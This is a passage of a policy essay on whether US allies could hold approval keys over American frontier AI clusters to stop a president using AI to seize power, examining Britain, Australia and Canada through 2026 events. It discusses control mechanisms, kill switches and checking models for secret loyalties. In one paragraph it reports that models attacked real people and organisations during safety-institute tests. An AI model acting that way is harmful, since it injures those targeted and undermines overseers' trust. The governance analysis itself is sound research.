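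The Commerce Department restored access in stages, starting in late June, when it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted most of the remaining restrictions, after Anthropic had added new safeguards and agreed to look for security risks and give the US government more early access to its models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users everywhere, allied or not, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to chosen partners. The European Commission was still asking for Mythos 5 in early July and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios noted that the department could withdraw access again whenever it chose.

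Officials acted in a hurry over a security flaw, using export-control law, which separates Americans from foreigners. Their action does not show that they distrust Britain as much as they distrust Russia. But no existing arrangement obliged them to warn an ally or hear its objections, and American rules let the government revoke an export licence without notice.

After the cut-off, leaders of the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted allies and firms. EU officials later made a similar request. The six G7 countries other than the United States had all been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, so Washington would easily have found grounds to vet them. Chavez reads the talks as a sign that allies want reliable access to American AI more than independence from it.

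He proposes that Washington bind itself to cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as diverting technology or stealing model weights. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and keep essential services such as health care running. These limits could start in export agreements and later be written into law, because a president can cancel an executive promise overnight and keep the power it was meant to restrain.

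Even a generous version of this channel would leave Washington in control of the kill switch. Chavez reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, presented a package of technology laws in June to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The laws would favour European-owned cloud services for sensitive government work. Chavez doubts this would solve the problem, since a European-owned service may still run on American chips and software.

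One post on the forum LessWrong, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, does connect the two kinds of switch. It describes a possible bargain in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them its best AI. Because the allies might fear that Washington would drop the deal once its AI was strong enough to do without them, the post proposes that they demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if it did.

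After June 2026, an allied government is more likely to want a key to protect its own access to US AI than out of concern for the American constitution. Such a government would be tempted to use its key whenever Washington restricted a model, even if the restriction was a response to a real security flaw. An agreement on keys would have to settle access separately, so that a dispute over access did not become a reason to use a key.

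### Data centres on allied soil

An ally can stop a cluster on its own territory without special chips, because its police can enter the building and its grid operator can cut the electricity. But little frontier compute is in allied countries today. In 2025, the United States had three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14 per cent, leaving about 11 per cent for all other countries, including the Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation.

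Phillips-Robins and colleagues want Washington to lead a coalition of democracies that builds more of the AI infrastructure outside the United States. They argue that electricity grids and local opposition will limit construction in America, and that many customers will need computing nearby. They would not rely on the Gulf to make up the difference, partly because its governments have close ties to China and partly because Iran struck Amazon data centres there in March 2026. The coalition would be a loose, informal network. Among other measures, members could approve one another's investments faster, set common rules for reporting AI incidents, and give each other preferential access to chips under a version of the Diffusion Rule that Washington would negotiate with its allies.

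One financial model estimates the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the model, delay reduces that value more than expensive electricity or the loss of tax breaks. A year's delay to an American project would cost about $540 million, over 5 per cent of its value. Such a project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Among the allies in the model, Finland and Canada are the most attractive locations.

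A company choosing sites for profit would therefore avoid three of MacAskill's eight allies unless they built faster. Governments could still direct it there, at some expense. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested using AUKUS to make Australia and Britain trusted partners in frontier AI, partly to get around bottlenecks in the United States (CNAS, 2025).

A government that hosts a data centre can inspect the building, tax the operator and require it to work with local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and think that hosts with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

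That would matter in a trade dispute. A president trying to seize power would care less about prices and lost customers, and he would still have all the clusters in the United States. Hosts could stop him only if he needed the machines in their countries, for instance because a large part of the project's compute was abroad, as MacAskill proposes. A host can also notice a very large run by measuring how much electricity a data centre draws, but it cannot tell from this whether the run is being used to design medicines or plan a coup.

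Who operates the data centre matters too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The data run to the third quarter of 2024 and cover about $360 billion of investment. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, because they tend to run the biggest ones. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56 per cent by value. Companies from the host country accounted for 11 per cent of the total value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent, so the true American share may be higher.

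An operator's nationality matters because governments can give orders to their own companies abroad. The researchers combined their figure with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 puts 76 per cent of capacity within reach of American law, and using the AI figure instead gives 80 per cent. Carnegie's numbers give about 81 per cent, made up of the three-quarters of AI clusters on American soil plus 56 per cent of the 11 per cent outside both the United States and China. Both sums are rough because they use money invested as a measure of computing power.

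Suppose a president ordered an American company to run a forbidden project in its Dutch data centre and the Dutch government ordered it to stop. Washington could fine the company, prosecute its executives at home or block its supply of chips. The Dutch could turn off the power, which would stop the work in that building, but the company could then move it to a cluster in Texas. A host government therefore holds a key that can stop local machines, but not one that the project needs in order to proceed. The president could also order the company to move the model out before the dispute began.

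American analysts have also noticed this leverage and consider it a danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. It adds that even close allies have laws on data and intelligence that may not match American interests. It recommends that Washington decide which kinds of work can safely go to which countries, rather than reject foreign data centres altogether.

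One natural division would keep training and research in the United States and answer users' questions on computers near them. That would give allies some control over the machines that serve their own citizens. But the copies of a model that a president might use as a workforce would run in American data centres, where no host country could control them.

### Customers, hosts and checks

In each of these decisions, American officials considered whether a country would keep technology away from China and whether it had something to contribute, but not whether its government would refuse an American president. The clearest evidence is the Bureau of Industry and Security's decision on 10 July 2026, nine days after Fable 5 returned, to move the UAE into the group of countries treated most favourably under export rules. The bureau's reasons included defence cooperation, an AI agreement, Emirati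 support in the American war against Iran and the country's own trade controls. They did not include democracy, since the UAE is an autocracy.

Squire Patton Boggs explains that the new status helps only buyers approved by name. For advanced chips, these are Emirati government bodies, eight American companies and two Emirati AI firms. The two firms' approval lapses after 270 days unless they become American companies. Chavez reports that officials have called their promise to keep supplying the UAE with chips "ironclad", so long as it meets their security terms. The UAE, an autocracy, thus received a firmer assurance of supply than the allies did when Fable 5 became unavailable.

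The lists are still somewhat useful for choosing keyholders. Washington is unlikely to share the details of a secret training run with a country it considers unsafe for chips, so the top tier is a rough first guide to which allies it would trust with secrets. It is rough because a chip sale reveals nothing classified, and because the rule treated Spain and Taiwan exactly like Britain. The lists don't measure democratic resilience or independence from Washington.

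Washington has occasionally accepted limits on its own power that benefited foreigners. In 2006, Chavez recalls, the *New York Times* revealed that the US Treasury was taking European data from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks. Allied governments forced changes, including European oversight of each request for data. Of these cases, this oversight is the closest to an allied approval key, and it applied to information that came from Europe. In 2007 the United States also committed to building future GPS satellites without the ability to deliberately degrade the civilian signal, giving up that power without handing control of it to anyone abroad.

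## Britain

Britain is the obvious first choice to hold a key. It belongs to both Five Eyes and AUKUS, it was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, and MacAskill, Belfield and Aschenbrenner all include it in their coalitions. But Leicht doubts that Britain would stay in a group that had to defy Washington. Two events in 2026 bear on this disagreement. The White House reportedly stopped British officials from testing new American models for about a month, and Britain refused to let American bombers attack Iran from its bases, then partly gave way the day after the war began.

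### What Washington shares

British and American codebreaking authorities signed the UKUSA agreement in secret in March 1946, and the two governments published it in 2010. Each side promised to share what it gathered from foreign communications, including intercepted messages, translations and methods of breaking codes. Either side can exclude something only if the other agrees. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, post staff to each other's sites.

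Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to frontier AI. In 1958, months after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb, the United States ended its postwar refusal to share nuclear secrets and signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, under which the two governments exchange classified information on weapon design. The United States has therefore shared secrets with British officials that are at least as dangerous as the details of a training run, and Britain has the vetted staff and secure buildings to handle them.

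Neither agreement covers commercial AI models. Britain examines those through the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry that tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, often before release. Its access has depended on the developers' cooperation and Washington's tolerance. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies jointly warned that models able to do serious harm in cyberspace were months from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). The same month, the American cut-off barred citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries from the strongest model then on sale.

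By August the institute again had inside access. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. Officials who have watched a model do this can better judge a request to deploy it than those who have only read its developer's summary.

The institute's access did not last. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had for the first time left the institute out of testing before a release. Two weeks later the same journalist reported, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the institute would not get either company's new models. On 11 October Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed a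 Telegraph story that the White House was reversing a decision to block British testing. The September reports described the companies as holding models back, but if the Telegraph was right, they were following their government.

During those weeks, a British keyholder would have had to approve or refuse Mythos 5.1 without having tested it. The institute could still study open-weight models, but it estimates that the best of these are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. UKUSA requires British consent before Washington can withhold something, but no similar rule protects the institute's access to models. A key might provide that protection. If a deployment needed a British signature, an official could refuse to sign for an untested model, which would give the White House a reason to let the institute test it.

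Britain can also withhold information. On 11 November 2025 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that London had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean more than a month earlier. British officials reportedly thought the American strikes were illegal and did not want to help choose the targets. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false, and Downing Street declined to discuss intelligence. The pause is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence on its own. The dispute over the bases a few months later is much better documented, and the British government had the same legal worry.

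### The refusal of February 2026

American bombers that operate from Europe use RAF Fairford, in Gloucestershire. Those that operate over the Indian Ocean use Diego Garcia, an island with a joint base and about 2,500 mostly American personnel. Under long-standing agreements, the United States needs Britain's consent to launch military operations from either base. Britain therefore already holds something like an approval key, though only law and custom enforce it.

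British consent is valuable because it gives American bombers bases closer to Iran. Fairford and Diego Garcia are each within about 2,500 miles of Iran's borders, while the bombers' base in Missouri is about 6,500 miles away, according to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*. In June 2025, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iranian nuclear sites, the British government made it known that any use of Diego Garcia would need its approval. The Americans never asked, and their bombers flew from Missouri and back in one night. In early 2026 President Trump was considering a campaign lasting weeks, for which the nearer bases mattered much more.

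On 19 February The Times reported that Britain had not given the US permission to use RAF bases to strike Iran. According to Padgett's *UK refuses to let Trump use RAF bases to strike Iran*, the government was worried that international law does not distinguish between a state that carries out an unlawful attack and one that knowingly helps. Trump had discussed Iran by telephone with the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on 17 February, and he criticised a different British policy the next day.

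Britain had agreed in May 2025 to hand sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius and to lease the base back for at least 99 years. The Trump administration had welcomed the deal. In February Trump called it a big mistake, in a post that also said he might need Diego Garcia and Fairford to attack Iran. The Times concluded that he had dropped his support because of the refusal. But he had already denounced the deal in January, during a quarrel with foreign leaders over Greenland, and a British minister said he had endorsed it again two weeks before the February post.

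Whatever his motive, his opposition stalled the deal. The bill to ratify it ran out of time in May, and in September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that Britain "can't go ahead without American support", according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain* (2026). Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reported that by November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to "recast" the arrangement.

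### The concession of 1 March

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February without British help. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states that had taken no part in the attack, where hundreds of thousands of British citizens were living or travelling. On 1 March Starmer (2026), in *PM statement on Iran*, announced that American aircraft could use British bases after all, for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers.

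The UK Government (2026) published its legal reasoning the same day. It relied on collective self-defence, which lets a state use force to help another that has suffered an armed attack and asks for help, if force is the only feasible response and stays necessary and proportionate. The permission covered strikes on missile facilities that Iran had used against regional allies "not involved in hostilities from the outset", but not strikes to protect Israel or American troops.

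Trump told The Telegraph that a refusal like Starmer's had "probably never happened between our countries before" and that the change of mind had taken "far too much time", according to AJ Bell's *UK's Keir Starmer in row with Donald Trump over Iran strikes decision*. On 2 March, Starmer told MPs that he had deliberately kept Britain out of the first strikes and stood by that decision (*Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, 2026). The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, accused him of using international law as cover for courting voters. Her party's chief legal spokesman in the Lords called the government's legal position "still weak and still wrong", according to Rozenberg's *UK will defend its allies*.

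Eighteen American bombers reached Fairford between 6 and 13 March and began flying missions on the 10th. On 20 March ministers widened the permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April. When American strikes resumed in July, British officials worried about Trump's threats to bomb civilian infrastructure, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026). Burnham, who was taking over from Starmer, kept the permission on the same terms. His office made no official statement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

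Britain's consent also carried risks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared in July that any base used to attack Iran was a legitimate target. In late September British police arrested six people over a suspected attack on Fairford, in which Burnham saw "strong indications" of an Iranian role. Turse (2026) reported in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* that the Americans flew twelve bombers home on 4 October for fear of a drone attack.

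### Whether the "defensive" limit meant anything

Five days after the concession, *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, questioned whether the limit could hold in practice. It noted that the same Iranian launcher might fire at a Gulf state one day and at Israel or an American base the next. American pilots would find it hard to accept that they could destroy missiles aimed at the Gulf states but not those aimed at their own forces, and Iran could not tell a permitted strike from any other.

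Britain may not have been able to tell what American bombers flying from RAF Fairford would strike in Iran. The campaign group Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) explains that the bombers flew under an American chain of command and could receive their targets after take-off. British officers in a joint operations centre can hold a "red card" to stop a British aircraft from attacking, but are unlikely to have one for American aircraft. The group opposes the war, and its account of the command arrangements is partly inference. But the Ministry of Defence declined to say whether it approved targets in advance or checked them afterwards. In April a defence minister told Parliament only that the government considers requests to use bases case by case, and would not comment on foreign operations.

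The limit probably restrained the Americans somewhat. Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher quoted in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), expected it to keep the number of sorties from Britain modest. But the British government had to rely on Washington's account of what each bomber did.

A keyholder who approved a model for a stated purpose would see only the licence application, even though a model licensed to find flaws in American networks can also attack other people's. British approval would be more useful if it covered things that chips or inspectors can check, such as which model runs, on how many chips and for how many days.

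### What the dispute implies for a key

Britain refused, and the Americans respected the refusal. Refusing was easy because the government only had to avoid saying yes. Stopping the flights in July would have meant withdrawing permission Washington already had, and Burnham did not try. Expiring licences would make withdrawing consent more like refusing it, since a British official could end consent by doing nothing.

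But Britain's refusal did not prevent the war. The United States had other airfields and its own long-range aircraft, so the refusal only made the first strikes harder to mount. A British key would be equally weak if it covered only some American clusters.

Starmer gave way once Iranian missiles were falling near British citizens, in a war the president had started over Starmer's objections. Chatham House's *Starmer’s handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) calls the pattern "gradual concessions". At the outset 59 per cent of British voters opposed the war, and two of Starmer's rivals who had supported it had to retreat. He still dropped his outright refusal one day into the fighting. A president who wanted a British signature could likewise act first by other means and then ask for limited help with the consequences, for example by provoking a cyberattack and requesting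 a powerful model to defend against it.

The law that helped Starmer refuse would not help much with a coup. He objected that Britain would be assisting an unlawful attack on another country. A president who used AI to seize power at home would be breaking American law, and Washington would call any foreign objection interference. A treaty could fill this gap, because the Ministerial Code, which sets the standards for British ministers, obliges them to comply with the law, including treaty obligations. If a treaty on keys forbade Britain to sign with its key unless, say, Congress had authorised the project and auditors had checked the model for secret loyalties, a prime minister could tell an angry president that Britain had no choice.

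### What Washington could take away

Britain depends on American help for its nuclear weapons. It builds its own warheads and submarines, and a prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but its Trident missiles come from a stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, judged in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if Washington withdrew all cooperation.

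The United States could cut off intelligence more quickly. Henry Kissinger briefly restricted intelligence sharing with Britain in 1973, during a quarrel with Edward Heath's government. In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press it into negotiations.

In the dispute over Iran, Trump insulted Starmer and blocked the Chagos deal, but there is no public evidence that he threatened Trident or the intelligence exchange. Retaliation would have hurt the United States too, since it calls Diego Garcia an almost indispensable platform and relies on GCHQ for part of its own intelligence. Chatham House notes that the relationship survived Harold Wilson's refusal to send troops to Vietnam. But both presidents wanted help with a foreign war and could manage without it. A president whose hold on power depended on a British signature would have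 much more reason to use every threat available to him.

A different prime minister might not have refused. Tony Blair reportedly argued that Starmer should have backed America from the beginning. How independent Britain would be as a keyholder therefore depends heavily on who is prime minister and what can restrain them.

### A prime minister with a majority

No constitutional text lets a British court strike down an Act of Parliament. A prime minister whose party controls the Commons can change almost any law, including one that created a keyholder. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. A party can also win a large majority of seats with a minority of the vote, as Labour did in 2024 when it took 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote. Courts can still hold ministers to existing law. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that Boris Johnson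 had suspended Parliament unlawfully, and MPs returned the next day.

A governing party can remove its leader quickly. Labour replaced Starmer with Burnham in July 2026 without a general election, and five of the last six changes of prime minister happened the same way. This safeguard works only against a leader who loses his colleagues' confidence. It also means a key held by the prime minister can pass within days to someone who has never led a party into an election.

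A bad British government could do only limited damage, because an approval key lets its holder block the use of an American cluster or sell its consent, but not run anything on the cluster. The danger is greatest if the American president and the British leader want the same thing, because Britain's approval then adds no protection.

Exclusion is the easiest test for Britain because Washington is unlikely to leave it out. Britain makes little that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere, so its influence comes from its bases, intelligence and researchers, including those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Other allies would be more likely to object if Britain were the only ally with a key.

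### Who in Britain should hold it

In practice, a person or an office would hold Britain's private key for signing licences. The obvious choice is a minister, probably the prime minister, who decided the base dispute. Ministers see the intelligence, can act within hours and answer to the Commons. But they also negotiate everything else with Washington. In the week that Starmer was refusing the use of the bases, he was also trying to save the Chagos deal, which gave the president leverage over him.

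**Parliament** has the better record of refusing. On 29 August 2013 the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a government motion on military action in Syria, and David Cameron dropped plans to join American strikes. Two days later Barack Obama announced that he would ask Congress first, and the strikes never took place. Britain's refusal had helped send the president to his own legislature, which is much of what the keys are for. But no law obliges a government to hold such a vote, and Starmer announced the concession of 1 March before MPs could debate it. Classified files also can't be shown to all 650 MPs. The Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who already see secret material, could read them, though the prime minister nominates its members. Parliament is better suited to rare decisions, such as leaving the scheme, than to licences that need renewing every few days.

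A **judge** already holds a comparable power over surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications must sign a warrant, and a serving or retired senior judge must approve it before it takes effect, an arrangement known as the double lock. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the judge reviews it within three working days. A judge has no trade deal to protect and is used to secret evidence. But judges decide whether a decision meets a legal standard, so they could do little with a key unless the treaty set clear conditions for signing.

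An **independent officer** could bring technical knowledge. The head of the AI Security Institute has the right staff but works under a minister. A better model is the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed early only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Such an officer could resist pressure from a prime minister. It is harder to justify letting an unelected official cause a crisis with the United States that the elected government would then have to manage.

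The institute could test the model and report to a minister and a judge, both of whom would have to sign. Requiring both signatures would lead to more wrongful refusals, but how much they matter depends on the other keyholders. Under MacAskill's founders' rule, it takes four allies to block a decision, so one overcautious British judge would seldom change the outcome. If Britain held the only allied key, that judge could stop every run.

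A determined Commons majority could abolish any of these arrangements, but the signing hardware could make abolition less useful. A prime minister who closed the judge's or officer's post could not sign in its place without also seizing its private key. The treaty could require the other keyholders to cancel that key as soon as the office lost its independence, and to accept a replacement only by agreement. Until they accepted one, the chips would treat Britain as having refused.

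## Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Australia, Canada and New Zealand receive much of the same intelligence as Britain through the Five Eyes, and MacAskill puts all three on his list of nine for that reason. They would be very different keyholders. Australia has spent decades making itself useful to American forces, and its access to advanced AI depends on American goodwill. Canada's economy and air defences are tied even more closely to the United States, yet the two governments have been in open conflict since 2025. In 1985 New Zealand refused something the United States badly wanted, and it has kept to that refusal despite the consequences.

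### What Washington shares with each

American companies normally need a State Department licence to export weapons or technical data about them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains that Congress told the president to waive this requirement for Australia and Britain once he certified that their export controls were comparable to America's. The State Department certified both countries on 15 August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) made the exemption final, with some changes, on 30 December 2025.

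Approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States can now exchange defence goods, data and services, including classified ones, without a licence. More than 700 British and Australian organisations have signed up. The United States still requires licences for a list of excluded technologies, Congress still reviews the largest sales, and nobody may pass an item to a fourth country without American permission.

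Canada has an older exemption, which covers only certain unclassified items. In 1999 the State Department removed several categories from it after finding that American defence goods had gone through Canada without authorisation. It widened the exemption again in 2001, after Canada had tightened its controls. New Zealand has no comparable exemption.

None of this applies to commercial AI models, which come under the Commerce Department's rules. The June 2026 order barred Australians, like all other foreign nationals, from Fable 5, even though the AUKUS exemption had been in effect for 21 months.

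Five Eyes membership has not brought early access to American government computing either. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. It joins the 17 US national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data into one platform, according to The Strategist's *Genesis, the National AI Plan*. In December the Energy Department, which runs the mission, signed agreements with 24 organisations. Sofi (2026) writes in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* that all of them were American and that the AUKUS partners got nothing equivalent. The list in the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* does include the consultancy Accenture, whose parent company is legally based in Ireland, but no allied government or laboratory.

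Japan, which is outside the Five Eyes, became the first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy announced the deal in *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). FedScoop reported that each country would give the other's researchers the same permissions as its own, and that officials expected to name more partners from among "strong allies" later in the year.

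Sofi notes that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so both governments must vet every researcher on a joint project. An Australian official who needed to examine a secret training run would be delayed by the same double vetting unless a treaty on keys removed the requirement.

### What "concurrence" means at Pine Gap

Australia already has a formal right to approve some of what the United States does on its soil, mainly at Pine Gap, a joint intelligence base near Alice Springs. The rule there is "full knowledge and concurrence". *Securing Australia's Sovereignty* (Marles, 2023), a statement to Parliament by Australia's defence minister, defines full knowledge as a detailed understanding of any capability or activity on Australian territory, and concurrence as Australia's approval of the presence of a capability or function. The United States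 consults Australia before it adds a new purpose or significantly changes an old one, but Australia does not necessarily approve each task.

A 2016 brief by the Australian Department of Defence calls this a right to "approve or deny" foreign activities, which sounds stronger than Marles's definition. A keyholder with the same right would approve the opening of a cluster and any change in its declared purpose, but not individual training runs or deployments. A president planning to seize power would use the cluster under its existing declared purpose, which would not require the keyholder's approval.

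The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) describes the 1963 debate over North West Cape, a station for communicating with American submarines. The Australian Labor Party demanded joint control over the individual orders that passed through the station, so that Australia could block an order to fire nuclear missiles. Gough Whitlam, later prime minister, called the principle "no annihilation without representation". Senior Labor figures were still making the demand in the early 1980s, but Bob Hawke, who became prime minister in 1983, accepted Australian approval of the base's general function instead.

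Australia did get staff inside Pine Gap. Marles told Parliament that half of the staff there are Australian and that the deputy chief has been an Australian since 1988. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Australia’s participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (2016), Australians also serve as mission directors in the operations room. Britain has no known equivalent arrangement for the American bombers at Fairford. Allied officers with the same access to an American data centre would know which model was running and who had ordered the work. Most proposals for inspectors would give them less information than that.

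Their government might still keep quiet. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether Pine Gap had played a part and whether Washington had warned him. According to his office's transcript, *Press conference*, he answered neither question and repeated that the United States had acted unilaterally. In October 2026, The New Daily's *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger* reported that the government was still refusing to say how intelligence from the base was used in American strikes on Iran.

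Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026) argues that the partnership is far less equal than ministers suggest. It also quotes a leaked National Security Agency document that repeats the Australian rule, so the Americans have at least recorded the promise. Whether Australia has ever used the rule to stop anything is secret. An allied key would need a record of refusals that the public, or at least a parliamentary committee, could read, because otherwise nobody could tell a careful keyholder from one who approved everything.

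Australian governments have set firm public conditions on US operations when they negotiated before the operations began. According to the Nautilus Institute's *B-52 operations in Australia 1979-1991* (2025), Malcolm Fraser, a conservative prime minister who strongly supported the alliance, spent a year negotiating over flights by American B-52 bombers. Washington publicly agreed that the aircraft would carry no weapons, that Australia would have to approve any change of mission, and that Fraser would tell Parliament about it. The United States normally refused to confirm or deny that a ship or aircraft was carrying nuclear weapons.

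### Whether Australia would refuse

In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) argues that Australia has no realistic way to make frontier AI. Only the United States and China do so, and Australia would not trust Chinese models with sensitive work. The most detailed Australian plan calls for A$4.5–5 billion, a tiny fraction of what Leicht's coalition would spend, and she thinks the resulting models would be too far behind American ones to replace them.

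Building data centres in Australia doesn't solve this, because American companies control most of the chips and cloud services inside them. Amazon will operate the cloud platform for Australia's top-secret material, which should open in 2027, and the government has no alternative at that level of secrecy. So a US president could threaten the computers that Australian intelligence officers use, as well as the supply of new models.

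Merchant recommends "managed dependence", in which Australia obtains written guarantees of access and makes itself harder to abandon by supplying processed minerals, hosting clusters that train American models, and testing models for national security risks. She says a country less close to Washington would also need to be able to threaten to withhold these contributions. She calls such a threat "incoherent" for a close ally, because Australia's assets are valuable to Washington only as part of a trusting relationship. Her case for training American models in Australia includes the assurance that the country would not use its control over the site against American interests, and she cites Pine Gap as evidence.

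A key is useless if its holder would never withhold a signature. Merchant writes about access to AI and does not discuss keys. An Australian minister could reply that stopping a coup serves American interests, but he would be saying this to a president who could cut off Australia's AI the same day.

Australia would probably refuse to sign a renewal if the evidence of a coup were unmistakable. It would gain very little by signing, because a president who no longer answered to Congress or the courts would have little reason to honour a promise about access. An ambiguous request is more dangerous. Officials would receive a plausible explanation and a renewal form due in two days, and refusing would put every Australian user's access to American AI at risk.

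Australia's response to the 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of what would happen next. When Trump asked allies to help protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Albanese's government would not send a warship. It did send a surveillance aircraft to the Middle East, and according to the headline of The Nightly's *Defence Minister concedes Australian surveillance plane is feeding intelligence*, the information was reaching the United States and Israel. The aircraft was a less conspicuous contribution than a warship, and a routine licence renewal would be less conspicuous still.

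In the past, Australia could bear the consequences of disagreeing with the United States. When Whitlam proposed a joint appeal to the United States and North Vietnam over the Vietnam War, Nixon shunned him. The Lowy Institute recounts that Whitlam eventually got an hour in the Oval Office in July 1973, without a state dinner or a welcome on the lawn. Australia now has more to lose. Under AUKUS, it expects to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. A president must first certify that each sale would not harm the US Navy's undersea strength, and could withhold the submarines by declining to certify.

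Australia's institutions are a better argument for giving it a key. Voting is compulsory, an independent commission runs elections, governments rarely control the Senate, and the High Court can strike down laws. In the most troubling recent episode, Prime Minister Scott Morrison had himself secretly appointed in 2020 and 2021 to run five departments alongside their ministers, most of whom did not know. Parliament has since required the government to publish such appointments. A treaty on keys should name the office that signs, so that a prime minister cannot quietly take it over.

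### Canada's break with Washington

Canada's defences are more closely tied to America's than any other ally's are. Since the late 1950s the two countries have run NORAD, a joint air-defence command with an American commander and a Canadian deputy. A Canadian general was directing operations at its headquarters on the morning of 11 September 2001.

Canada has shared control of American nuclear weapons. From the end of 1963, American warheads armed Canadian air-defence missiles, and nobody could use them without the authority of both governments. This was a practical example of joint consent, though it covered weapons on Canadian soil and so gave Ottawa no say over anything in the United States.

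The episode that led to it is less encouraging. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker had hesitated for years to accept the warheads. On 30 January 1963 the State Department publicly contradicted his account of the negotiations. His cabinet was already divided, and his government fell within a week. Lester Pearson, who had promised to accept the warheads, won the April election. The US could put similar public pressure on a keyholder whose colleagues disagreed about a refusal.

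Relations broke down again in 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state. Mark Carney became prime minister in March and said within two weeks that the old relationship, built on deepening economic integration and close military cooperation, was "over". He said that Canada should no longer send three-quarters of its military capital spending to the United States, and his government negotiated entry to the European Union's defence procurement fund. At Davos in January 2026, he described "a rupture, not a transition" in world affairs, warned that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon, and urged middle powers to act together.

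Carney has since taken a similar approach to AI. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026), a column about how middle powers might work around American dominance, links that thinking to his visit to Europe in September. Leicht also places Canada in the core of a coalition that would build frontier AI without the United States. But Canada has no substitute for American models yet. Merchant observes that its main AI developer, Cohere, is falling further behind the frontier and turning to business customers.

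So Canada has a stronger motive than Australia to refuse an American president, but also more to lose. Roughly three-quarters of its goods exports go to the United States. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25 per cent surcharge on the electricity it sells to three American states, then suspended it the next day after Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium. In June Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later.

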